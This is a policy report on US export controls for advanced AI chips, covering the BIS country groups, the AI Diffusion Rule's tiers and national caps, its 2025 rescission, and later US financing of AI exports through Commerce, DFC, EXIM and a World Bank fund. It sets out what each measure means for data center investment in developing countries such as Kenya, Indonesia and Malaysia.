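| D:1, national security | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Moldova, Mongolia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan, Viet Nam, Yemen | Presumption of approval |
| D:4, missile technology | Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan, Yemen | Presumption of approval |
| D:5, arms embargo | Afghanistan, Burma, Cambodia, Central African Republic, China, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and others | Presumption of denial |

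BIS said it added all of these countries because chips might travel through them to China or Macau. The lists are not well suited to that purpose, since BIS had drawn them up to deal with other dangers. D:1 consists mostly of former Soviet republics and their old allies in Asia. Malaysia, where Chinese companies were about to lease data center space on a large scale, is on none of the three lists, and neither are Indonesia and Kenya. The headquarters test described earlier covers part of that gap by requiring a license for Chinese-owned buyers anywhere. BIS wanted to stop Chinese cloud companies from setting up servers abroad and training AI models there.

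For the 16 borrowers in D:1 and D:4, the change mainly meant paperwork and delay, and it let BIS see who was buying. It was much harder on the D:5 countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is on the list because of an arms embargo, but the listing now also makes it harder for a bank in Kinshasa to buy an AI server. Raxio can rent out space for ordinary servers in the data center it is developing there, but a tenant with advanced AI chips would have to overcome a presumption of denial on its license application.

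By August 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* no longer listed the United Arab Emirates in group D, and it listed Cambodia under one of the group's headings instead of two.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2024 BIS created a way for data centers in countries that needed licenses to receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Operators had to pass a security review to become "validated end users." On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS made this program part of a much broader rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions based on the destination, the buyer and the quantity. Companies had until May 15 to comply.

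The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- The top tier was the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies from these places could install chips there without a license once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions.
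- The bottom tier was Macau and the D:5 countries, where the presumption of denial stayed in force.
- Everyone else was in the middle tier, including Kenya, Indonesia, Malaysia, India and Brazil.

BIS chose the top-tier countries based on whether their governments had measures against diversion and whether their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. No low- or middle-income country was included.

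A buyer in the middle tier had several ways to get chips. The simplest was the exemption for small orders, which let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,699 H100s, without a license. The exemption covered only direct sales to the final owner of the chips, not purchases through a distributor.

For larger orders, the seller needed a license, and BIS presumed approval until the country reached its national cap:

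790,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,832 TPP per H100 = about 49,900 H100s

The cap covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole. Once it was reached, BIS would refuse further applications from buyers headquartered outside the top tier. Small orders under the exemption did not count toward the cap, and chips stopped counting if they broke down or left the country. BIS could raise the cap by up to 100 percent if the country's government gave assurances that it would protect the chips.

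According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the remaining routes were for approved operators, whose chips did not count toward the national cap. A national validated end user could come from any country outside the bottom tier. Its limit applied to each country where it operated and rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. BIS set the limits about 12 months behind its estimate of the cluster size the most advanced models would need.

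A universal validated end user had to come from the top tier. With one approval, it could build data centers almost anywhere outside the bottom tier, as long as it kept most of its AI compute in the top tier. A US cloud company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI compute in the top tier and at least 50 percent in the United States. It could put up to 25 percent in the middle tier, but no more than 7 percent in any one country.

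Both kinds of operator had to meet strict rules on physical security, cybersecurity, staff and suppliers. The owner of the chips, rather than the owner of the building, had to apply. If another company ran the chips, it needed approval too. BIS could also ask for written assurances from others involved in the site. A colocation company with a loan from IFC would therefore have needed a tenant that could pass the review, and might have had to give assurances about its own physical security.

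The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. BIS would normally refuse to let companies from outside the top tier receive the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, which no openly published model was known to have reached. Companies from the top tier could store such weights in middle-tier countries if they took specified precautions. BIS put no new limits on using a finished model over the internet, so a hospital in Kenya could still send requests to the most advanced American models.

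### What Kenya or Indonesia could have received

Neither Kenya nor Indonesia is in group D, so most buyers there had needed no license before. The next table converts each route into H100s and megawatts, based on the 10.2 kilowatts that a server with eight H100s can draw. The megawatt figures exclude cooling.

| Route | Limit in million TPP | H100s | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,699 | 2.2 |
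| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 64 |
| National cap with full government assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 | 127 |
| One national operator, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 127 |
| One national operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 344 |
| One national operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 408 |
| One universal operator that owns 1 million H100s | 7 percent of its total | 70,000 | 89 |

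A Kenyan bank that wanted 100 H100s to run a model on its customers' records could buy them directly from the manufacturer under the exemption, and could buy another 1,599 that year. An Indonesian phone company that wanted 10,000 would need a license, and its order would use up a fifth of the national cap. Five such orders would exhaust the cap, and the next company would have to become an approved operator, rent chips from one or wait for the Indonesian government to obtain a higher cap.

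A national cap of 64 megawatts is slightly more than the first phase of the Malaysian campus that AIIB is financing. The cap would also have allowed fewer chips over time, because BIS fixed it in TPP and newer chips have more TPP each. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, converts the cap to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would use only 44 megawatts at roughly 2 kilowatts each. CSIS estimates that by 2027 the cap might have allowed about 6,400 of the chips then on sale. The total computing power would be the same, but a country that stayed at its cap would fall further behind as data centers elsewhere improved.

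The national cap was still large, at around six times the total TPP of the cluster that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. CSIS estimates that the cluster had about 25,000 Nvidia A100s, older chips that each have about a third of an H100's TPP.

### The security argument

BIS justified the rule partly by the amount of computing that advanced AI requires. Developers had increased the computing used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and for a given design, more computing generally produced a more capable model. US agencies expected the next generation of models to improve military systems and make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks. Governments can control the chips needed to train such a model more easily than the knowledge of how to train it, because chips are physical objects that can be counted and traced.

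China was the main concern, and controlling direct sales was not enough. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and evidence of smuggling through third countries has since grown considerably. A worldwide license requirement would let BIS see where large orders went, while the caps would leave fewer spare chips in places from which they could be diverted. The exemption for small orders looks like the weakest part of this design, because BIS set no limit on the number of buyers in a country. A smuggler with ten shell companies could have tried to obtain almost 17,000 H100s a year. Each buyer had to certify how much it had received, and sellers had to report shipments above about 200 H100s, but these records would have helped investigators only if they checked who the buyers were.

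BIS also had reasons to care where the largest data centers were, even if no chips were diverted. A thief who copies a model's weights can send them anywhere instantly, and nobody can recover them. A hostile or unstable host government might also seize a data center or gain access to it. BIS wanted the largest clusters in countries it trusted to guard against these risks, and the one-year lag elsewhere would give officials time to study each generation of models before the means to train it spread.

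The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a commercial aim, calling it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

This reasoning supports limits on very large clusters better than it supports national caps. Fifty thousand chips spread over a dozen hospitals, universities and phone companies would be of little use for training a frontier model, but they would have used up the cap just as fast as one huge data center. The diversion argument does apply to scattered chips, but if diversion was the reason for the caps, they should have varied with the risk and with each country's legitimate demand. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that every country would have had the same allocation. India, with 1.4 billion people, would have had the same cap as Iceland, with about 400,000.

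### The objections

Many governments learned from the rule that Washington considered them second-class partners. The middle tier grouped India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland with Yemen, and it also included Poland and the Baltic states, which have strongly supported American security policy. CSIS thought the deliberate lag would cause particular resentment. Even a country that had little chance of building a frontier model will object if another government forbids it to try. BIS had stated its two tests for the top tier but not what a country would have to do to pass them. CSIS proposed clear requirements for promotion and an intermediate tier with higher caps for countries that had already invested heavily.

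The rule also gave large American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Amazon or Microsoft could get one approval and build in dozens of countries. An Indonesian competitor had to satisfy the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, preferably with a promise from its own government, and might have had to replace Chinese networking equipment. The advantage was smaller for American companies with less compute, because the 7 percent limit was a percentage of each company's total compute. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably put it over the limit.

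This matters to lenders because a data center with a large loan can't wait long for tenants. CSIS describes an owner in Malaysia who has installed expensive cooling for AI chips and must choose a tenant. The loan payments fall due whether or not a local tenant has its approval, so the owner will probably lease to an American cloud company that can move in at once. The lender gets its money back and the country gets a data center, but a foreign company controls the chips. The White House would have counted that as a success, but for a government that wanted its own AI industry, it was a reason to oppose the rule.

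The license terms were also awkward for lenders. Applicants needed a firm purchase order, licenses normally lasted a year, and BIS declined to set caps beyond 2027. A bank approving a ten-year loan in 2025 could not have known how many chips the data center would be allowed to hold in 2028.

Critics also feared that buyers would turn to China, which had little to sell them in early 2025. CSIS cites estimates of 280 to 400 trillion operations per second for Huawei's Ascend 910B, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. It expected China to make 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025 and to need most of them at home, while American companies were on course to have 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone. CSIS was more concerned that, in the longer term, countries in the middle tier might build on Chinese open models, which need less American hardware, or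 pool their money to develop simpler chips of their own. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many would have done so. Switching would have been costly, and the rule still let them rent American computing power.

A few developing countries would have found small purchases easier. Buyers in Uzbekistan, Egypt and Pakistan had needed licenses since November 2023, even for a single advanced server. Under the new exemption, a buyer there could have imported up to 1,699 H100s a year without a license.

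### Would the caps have limited the poorest countries?

The national chip caps almost certainly would not have limited Africa's data centers. Those data centers used 1.5 million megawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 171 megawatts including cooling, which is less than the combined caps of three countries. Forty-six African countries were in the middle tier, and their caps together would have allowed more than 2,900 megawatts of H100s. Africa Data Centres' expansion across several countries would have filled less than half of one national cap, even if all of it had been for AI chips.

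Countries such as Rwanda and Kenya would have run out of money long before they reached the cap. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s cost roughly $1.25 billion. Rwanda's annual output is about $14 billion, so filling its cap would have taken about 9% of a year's GDP, not counting the building, the servers or the electricity. Kenya is richer, but it too would have needed a very large foreign investor to come close. That investor would probably have been an American cloud company with a separate allowance.

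Of the 26 countries that the World Bank classed as low-income in early 2025, nine were on BIS's D:5 list: Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Syria. They had no chip allowance under a country cap and no exemption for small orders, so a university in Kinshasa that wanted a single server with eight H100s would still have faced a presumption of denial.

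Elsewhere, the ban on using the exemption for sales through distributors could have caused more trouble than the cap. A university in Malawi would usually buy from a local or South African reseller rather than directly from an American manufacturer, so the sale would have needed a license, which it had not needed before the Diffusion Rule. Approval was likely, but a reseller might have decided that one server did not justify an application.

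The caps would have mattered a great deal in the larger middle-income countries, which also receive most of the development money for data centers. CSIS, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected these developments:

| Country | Plans as of early 2025 | National caps needed to fill them with H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 3,500 megawatts by 2027, nearly half for AI | About 27 for the AI half |
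| India | About 3,000 megawatts | 47 |
| Indonesia | One campus of up to 500 megawatts | 8 |
| Brazil | One proposed campus of 4,750 megawatts | 75 |

The last column overstates the shortage. Many of these sites would also have held ordinary servers, some would never have opened, and approved operators would have brought chips outside the caps. India had some protection because its plans depended heavily on American cloud companies. Malaysia had less because so many of its customers were Chinese. CSIS expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027. ByteDance could still rent chips from a Malaysian company that had bought them. Under the Diffusion Rule, that company would have had to compete for a share of 64 megawatts or pass a security review with close scrutiny of its Chinese connections.

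Development lenders' projects range from well below a national cap to well above it. The sites that IFC helped Raxio build in Africa would not have come near the cap. YCO's planned 300-megawatt project in the Philippines would have needed almost five times the cap if its tenants had filled it with H100s, so it would have depended on an approved operator, most likely an American one.

### The decision not to enforce the rule

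The Trump administration had time to reconsider the rule during the four months that BIS gave companies to prepare. CSIS had predicted in February that the administration would probably keep and expand the rule. BIS had already started counting exports against the national caps and had set up a public dashboard showing how much of its cap each country had used.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department dropped the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected mainly that the rule would have held back American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. He promised to share American AI with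 "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. The administration soon developed this approach into an export promotion program.

On the same day, BIS issued guidance on how to spot chips being diverted to China through third countries, and warned companies about letting Chinese AI models train or run on American chips. It also warned of the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. This made Ascend chips a less attractive alternative to American ones for a data center in Malaysia or Kenya, since buyers might now get into trouble with the United States. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that exporters would have to do more checks, even as more countries became open to them.

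The press release could not itself repeal the rule, however. BIS said it would publish a formal repeal and later a replacement, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS gave no timetable and did not say what the replacement would contain. The status of the repeal was also unclear. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) and Baker McKenzie both reported that the government had "initiated" a rescission, while the release, which BIS updated within three days, refers to "a rescission" as already announced.

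In practice the 2023 rules applied again. Chip exports to Viet Nam, Egypt and Pakistan still needed licenses, those to D:5 countries still faced a presumption of denial, and those to most buyers in Kenya and Indonesia needed no license. But the Diffusion Rule remained in the published regulations, so a company that shipped H100s to Jakarta in June 2025 without a license was breaking a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. That promise was probably enough for a single shipment, but it was less useful to a bank considering a ten-year loan, which had to guess what the replacement rule would require.

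## The United States finances AI exports, July 2025 to 2026

On July 23, 2025, ten weeks after dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program within 90 days. Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), also directed federal lenders to support the program as far as the law allows. The administration wanted the rest of the world to adopt American AI and depend less on AI from "our adversaries". The new program is supposed to help countries pay for computing power, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have limited how much of it they could import. Exporters must still follow the license rules.

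### What a package contains

The program promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine everything a foreign buyer needs to use AI, from chips to finished applications. Groups of companies, called consortia, propose the packages. *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) contains the rules. It comes from the International Trade Administration, which promotes exports and, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department.

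| Layer | Contents | Main nationality rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networks, cloud services | US content of at least 51 percent normally suffices |
| 2. Data | Systems for preparing and labeling data | No provider from a "country of concern" |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | US owners hold and control at least 51 percent |
| 4. Security | Protection of models and systems | No provider from a "country of concern" |
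| 5. Applications | Software for schools, clinics, farms and so on | No provider from a "country of concern" |

US law lists the countries of concern, which include China. Companies based or majority-owned in these countries may not join a consortium, even as subcontractors or local partners. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may come from companies in other foreign countries if an American company deploys and supports them. Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, are not allowed.

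AI servers could have trouble passing the 51 percent test. Commerce counts the value from manufacturing in the United States, and Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan. A package that falls short can still qualify if Commerce decides it serves the national interest.

The lead company, or "anchor member", must be American and have no foreign parent. Foreign companies may join, and in exceptional cases a "national champion" may supply the AI model or most of the hardware, but only for its home country. For example, an Indian developer's model could go into a package for India but not into one for Kenya.

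The administration presents this as support for AI sovereignty, a government's aim to control the chips, data centers, models or data its country's AI depends on. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) argues that most countries cannot control all of these and should spread their dependence over several suppliers. Buying all five layers from one American group would concentrate that dependence. But the program also lets buyers choose individual layers, so a government could buy American servers and run a local model on them.

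### What a designated package receives

Commerce "designates" the packages it approves. US officials then recommend these packages to foreign governments, Commerce refers the packages to federal lenders, and BIS prioritizes their license applications. The International Trade Administration does not guarantee any of this help. BIS and the lenders keep their own standards, so priority may speed up a decision without making approval more likely.

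A consortium can apply without a buyer, which made applying easy. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that Commerce had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as it had expected. Officials worried about having too few staff. In November, Commerce chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The chosen consortia receive government support but are not guaranteed an export contract. A second route, for groups formed around a specific foreign deal, was due to open on November 30. Those groups need to cover only the layers that the deal requires.

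*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that Snowflake and Salesforce were selected as lead companies. Some lead companies, including these two, mainly sell software. Their customers may be able to use existing data centers, so the number of consortia is a poor guide to how much computing capacity the program will add abroad.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. IFC's loan to AirTrunk raised the same doubt. Microsoft has little need for help reaching a rich government that already wants its services. The program could make more difference to a buyer that wants American technology but cannot borrow the money to buy it.

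### DFC's higher ceiling

The executive order calls on EXIM and DFC to use their loans, guarantees and other financing for the selected packages. Other federal money can pay for technical assistance and feasibility studies.

A December 2025 law raised the ceiling on DFC's total outstanding commitments from $60 billion to $205 billion. The $145 billion increase is almost a hundred times what the development lenders in the earlier table have put into data centers since 2021.

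The law also widened the list of countries where DFC can invest. Just before the president was due to sign it, Flatley and Deaux (2025) interviewed Conor Coleman, DFC's head of investments, for *US development-finance agency targets AI, minerals in expansion*. Coleman called AI data centers of "massive importance" and spoke of a "digital Silk Road" to combat foreign adversaries, a phrase better known as the name of China's program. But he expected DFC's newly allowed investments in rich countries to go mainly to mineral processing, in places like Canada and Australia. He also named Latin America as a focus.

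It is uncertain how much of this will reach data centers in poorer countries. Coleman wants DFC to take more risk by providing mezzanine finance and buying shares. This could help a small developer that has a good site but too little equity, just as IFC's quasi-equity is meant to help YCO in the Philippines. He also wants private investors to put in two to four dollars for every dollar from DFC. That target favors countries where investors are already willing to fund data centers, so Brazil has a much better chance than Malawi.

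### How EXIM's content rules enlarge a loan

EXIM (2026) launched its ExportAI Initiative on May 21, 2026. It is now called ExportSI, because an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", whatever its capabilities. EXIM offers insurance and guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones. Building a foreign data center would be a long-term deal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026). EXIM has plenty of room to lend, since it was using about $34 billion of its $135 billion ceiling, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*.

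EXIM exists to support American jobs, so it limits its financing according to how much of a product is American. Under the standard rule, EXIM supports either 85 percent of the net contract price or the full value of the US content, whichever is lower. One of EXIM's examples is a $10.3 million agricultural contract with $8 million of US content. Eighty-five percent of the price would be at most $8.8 million, so EXIM supports the lower amount, $8 million.

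For AI products that Commerce has designated, EXIM will now count some foreign content as well. EXIM gives an example in which this adds more than $80 million, or about a third. That implies roughly these amounts:

Standard rule: $80 million × 3 = $240 million

New rule: $240 million + $80 million = $320 million

A contract for $376 million with $240 million of US content would fit these figures, assuming the 85 percent limit still applies and EXIM counts enough of the foreign content to reach it. The buyer would have to raise the other $136 million itself under the standard rule, but only $56 million under the new one. For a company in Kenya or Indonesia, where long-term commercial loans are expensive, that difference could decide whether the project goes ahead.

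The change suits AI servers because much of their value comes from Taiwanese factories. However, EXIM's standard policy also requires exporters to ship the goods from the United States. If that still applies, a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Jakarta would not qualify, even if it met the content rules. EXIM can also finance local goods and services worth up to 40 or 50 percent of the net contract price, which might pay for part of the building.

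Advanced Nvidia chips that need a Commerce export license must have it before an EXIM-backed deal can proceed, according to Parameter's *U.S. Launches Export Financing Program to Boost American AI Chip Sales Globally*. Commerce's designation of a package does not remove that requirement. A buyer in Viet Nam could therefore have a designated package and an EXIM guarantee and still be waiting for a license from BIS.

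In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told foreign governments that American companies could build large AI data centers for them: "They build it; it's yours" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). But under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian buyer that wanted to own the chips would need a license, while an American cloud company would not.

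### Signed deals

EXIM's clearest data center deal is in the Ivory Coast, and it came before ExportAI. EXIM guaranteed financing for a national data center that the American company Cybastion is supplying to the government, which will use it to store public records and run digital services (EXIM, 2026). EXIM gave no amount and did not mention AI chips, so the deal is weak evidence that EXIM would finance thousands of Nvidia chips in a similar country.

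Chips can take months to arrive after a deal is announced, as the much larger deals in the Gulf show. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus whose first phase should hold about 100,000 Blackwell chips. Five months later, the United States had still not authorized the exports, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025). Nor had anyone disclosed a license for the first 18,000 chips bound for Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. Chavez expected licenses for both countries to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to give the United States inspection rights.

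Both buyers had oil money and could afford to wait, unlike a developer in a poorer country with a construction loan to repay.

### Treasury's fund at the World Bank

The administration announced several more programs at the New Delhi summit where Kratsios spoke. According to MeriTalk, they included up to 5,000 Peace Corps volunteers over five years to help countries use American AI, and a $200 million State Department program for AI smartphones in the Indo-Pacific. The Treasury Department was also launching a fund at the World Bank.

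The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the fund's purpose as helping countries "overcome AI adoption barriers". Kratsios described the fund more narrowly, as one of the programs to help developing countries with financing "as they import the American AI stack". A country could overcome adoption barriers without American imports, for example by training nurses, digitizing land records or renting a model from a French company.

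Neither Treasury nor the World Bank appears to have published the fund's size, donors, rules or first projects by early December 2026. Treasury's *International Programs Congressional Budget Justification FY 2027* does not name the fund. The closest item is a request for $32.3 million that Treasury could give to international financial institutions and the trust funds they manage. That money must also cover many other purposes and is less than half of the $75 million Congress provided for 2026.

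Even a small sum could support a lot of lending if Treasury used it for guarantees. Treasury has used $31 million of earlier appropriations to support $3 billion in guarantees, two-thirds of it for energy and infrastructure in India and Indonesia. At that ratio, a tenth of the new request could back about $300 million in loans. Congress would first have to restore Treasury's authority to issue such guarantees.

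An AI fund is also in tension with what Treasury asks of the World Bank. In *Statement by Scott Bessent*, submitted to the Bank's Development Committee in April, Treasury Secretary Bessent (2026) says he wants the Bank to concentrate on reducing poverty and increasing growth. He opposes using it for "business that the private sector could do on its own". He also criticizes IFC for falling short of a 2018 pledge to make 40 percent of its new commitments in the poorest and most fragile countries. In October he again told the Bank to return to its core mission (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026).

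The data center loans described earlier do little to meet that pledge. IFC has put about $966 million into data centers since 2024, counting Bangkok, and only the $100 million for Raxio went to Africa. If Treasury's fund helped IFC lend more in Malaysia, it would worsen the problem Bessent describes. Paying for computing in Mozambique or Tanzania would fit his priorities much better, though American companies would sell less there.

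### The charter question

Under its governing treaty, the Articles of Agreement, IBRD may not require a borrower to spend a loan in any particular member's territory. It also may not interfere in members' politics or let a government's political character influence its decisions, which must be based only on economic considerations.

If Tanzania borrowed $50 million from the World Bank for hospital computers, a condition that it spend the money in the United States would plainly break the rule. A condition that it buy American brands is slightly different, because much of the money for an Nvidia server could end up in Taiwan. A lawyer could argue that this condition ties the loan to a company's nationality, not to a territory. The argument is weak, because the Articles also require the Bank to ensure that borrowers use loans economically and efficiently, and excluding a cheaper or better supplier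 because of its nationality works against that.

However, the fund might not make loans. The World Bank also manages trust funds, which pool donors' money, and its *2024 trust fund annual report* (2024) describes some large ones as independently governed. The ban on tying loan proceeds does not obviously apply to grants from such a fund. IDA's separate Articles also let it accept restrictions that a donor attaches to supplementary money. But the ban on political activity covers the Bank and its officers regardless of who supplied the money. A grant that made a Bank loan cheaper on condition that the borrower bought American products would also be hard to separate from the loan.

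The United States would probably answer that nobody is tying finance to American suppliers. Kratsios said that the United States wanted to win "on the merits" and was not seeking to lock countries in to its suppliers. Bessent asks for more competition in Bank-financed contracts, more weight on quality and closer scrutiny of state-owned bidders. In its budget request, Treasury says more bluntly that it wants American firms to win more of these contracts. It can point to the Asian Development Bank, which gives quality half the weight in most international tenders. If a tender is open to everyone and gives quality and cybersecurity a lot of weight, an American supplier may well win it without any breach of the Articles.

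Other shareholders, especially China, could reply that a fund launched to promote one member's exports is not neutral, and that its managers could write the quality criteria to suit American products. An exclusion would look political if it were based on Huawei's nationality rather than on a documented security flaw in a product. The Bank's staff might add that buying the technology is easier than adapting it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that countries must also adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions.

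The fund would fit the Articles if it paid for advice, training and purchases through open tenders, even if most of the winners were American, but not if the Bank made American supply a condition of its own loans. The White House's description is compatible with the first version, while Kratsios's is close to the second.

### What China offers

China has combined loans with technology exports for much longer than the United States. It introduced the Digital Silk Road in 2015 as part of its Belt and Road infrastructure program. Chinese state banks lend to foreign governments, which use the money to buy networks and data centers from Chinese companies, often Huawei. The loans are usually tied to Chinese suppliers, much as EXIM ties its loans to American exports. The World Bank does not tie its loans to one country's suppliers.

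This approach has produced working data centers in Africa. Senegal opened a national one near Dakar in 2021 with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment. In 2019, Kenya agreed to a package worth about $170 million for a data center and "smart city" systems at Konza, outside Nairobi, with Huawei as the contractor. Like EXIM's project in the Ivory Coast, these data centers mainly serve government and hold ordinary servers. Huawei also rents out computing power from its own cloud sites, including ones in Johannesburg and Cairo, so customers don't have to pay for a building.

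Exporting AI chips has been harder. In May 2025, days after BIS warned buyers about Huawei's Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of them by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, and Huawei said it had sold none there. The episode shows how sensitive such a purchase had become, but it is weak evidence of what Huawei can supply in late 2026.

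The United States can also use access to Nvidia chips to push Chinese suppliers out. According to Chavez, the Emirati company G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies as it deepened its partnership with Microsoft. G42 could pay for the replacements, but a government that still owes money for a Huawei data center may not be able to. If an American package required that government to start again, it would have to pay for the new package on top of its existing debt.

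Many governments own the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), so its loan for BytePlus's site in Malaysia does not count as Chinese state finance. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may still be as suspicious of BytePlus's chips there as it would be if the Chinese state had financed the site.

### Pax Silica

The US State Department leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply of minerals, chips and other things AI needs. The group started in December 2025 with mostly rich members, such as Japan and South Korea. India, a lower-middle-income country, joined at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. India signed a separate AI partnership with the United States. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* describes this partnership as friendly to entrepreneurs. In August, the State Department launched a program to speed up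 trade in AI-related goods with its allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

India has engineers, large technology companies and a huge market to offer Pax Silica. Many poorer countries have minerals instead, and the administration had signed more than 28 mineral agreements by July 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* places Zambia, a major copper producer, outside the group.

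Joining does not in itself bring a country chips or money, because BIS still decides on licenses, and EXIM and DFC still decide on each loan. DFC's priorities may matter more to a country like Zambia than membership. Coleman called minerals a key priority for the expanded agency, so American money for a copper refinery may well come sooner than money for a data center.

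## The World Bank's case for compute, late 2025 to October 2026

The World Bank's research starts from what poorer countries lack, whereas the American programs start from what US companies can sell. Compute is one of four categories of need in the Bank's 2025 digital report. The others are connectivity, context (data in local languages and about local conditions) and competency (the skills to use and adapt AI).

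Compute is the easiest of the four to buy from abroad. A hospital in Malawi, for example, cannot buy patient records in Chichewa that no one has digitized, so a country that builds a data center may still lack the data to make good use of it.

ChatGPT shows how much the other needs matter, because people in most countries can use it over the internet without a data center nearby. By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that year's World Development Report. Only 23 percent of people in low-income countries used the internet at all in 2025, against 94 percent in high-income ones, according to the World Bank (2026). As shares of the whole population:

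High-income countries: 94 percent × 25 percent = about 23.5 percent

Low-income countries: 23 percent × 0.7 percent = about 0.16 percent

People in high-income countries were roughly 150 times as likely to use ChatGPT as people in low-income countries. Differences in internet access explain a factor of four. Among people who were already online, those in high-income countries were still 36 times as likely to use it, and a data center in Lilongwe, Malawi, would have done little to close that gap.

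### Why private companies build too little

The digital report gives several reasons why private investors leave poorer countries short of compute. One is that very few companies control the supply. Nvidia had 92 percent of the market for data center graphics processors in 2023, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about two-thirds of the cloud market. A small buyer has little bargaining power with any of them.

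Some benefits also go to people who never pay the owner. A university cluster may train engineers who later start companies, but the owner cannot bill those companies, so private investors may build less than the country could use. Other people also bear the pollution and strain on the grid, so investors may build too much where electricity and water are too cheap.

Utilities, cloud companies and local businesses also face a coordination problem, because each waits for the others. A utility will not build a power line without a large customer, a cloud company will not come without reliable power, and local businesses will not move their records to a cloud that keeps failing. Unclear rules on data make all of them more cautious, and the engineers who could run the equipment often leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

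Some of these are market failures and some are just costs. Chips are expensive partly because they are scarce, and weak demand is a good reason not to build. If a data center in Malawi would stand half empty because few local businesses can afford its services, a subsidy would move the loss from investors to taxpayers. The coordination problem is a better argument for a development loan, because the project could pay for itself once the power line, the data center and the customers were all in place.

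### Owning, renting and sharing

The World Bank compares the ways of getting compute without recommending one for everybody.

| | Advantages | Drawbacks | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | Full control, early use of new chips | High initial cost, frequent replacement, no spare capacity for peaks | Steady, heavy use and strict legal requirements |
| Renting | Low initial cost, capacity on demand | Costly for heavy use, hard to change provider, fees for moving data out | Irregular use, experiments, most small organizations |
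| Sharing | Lower cost per user, less exposure to local disasters | Partners must agree on law, security and who pays | Small countries with good networks |

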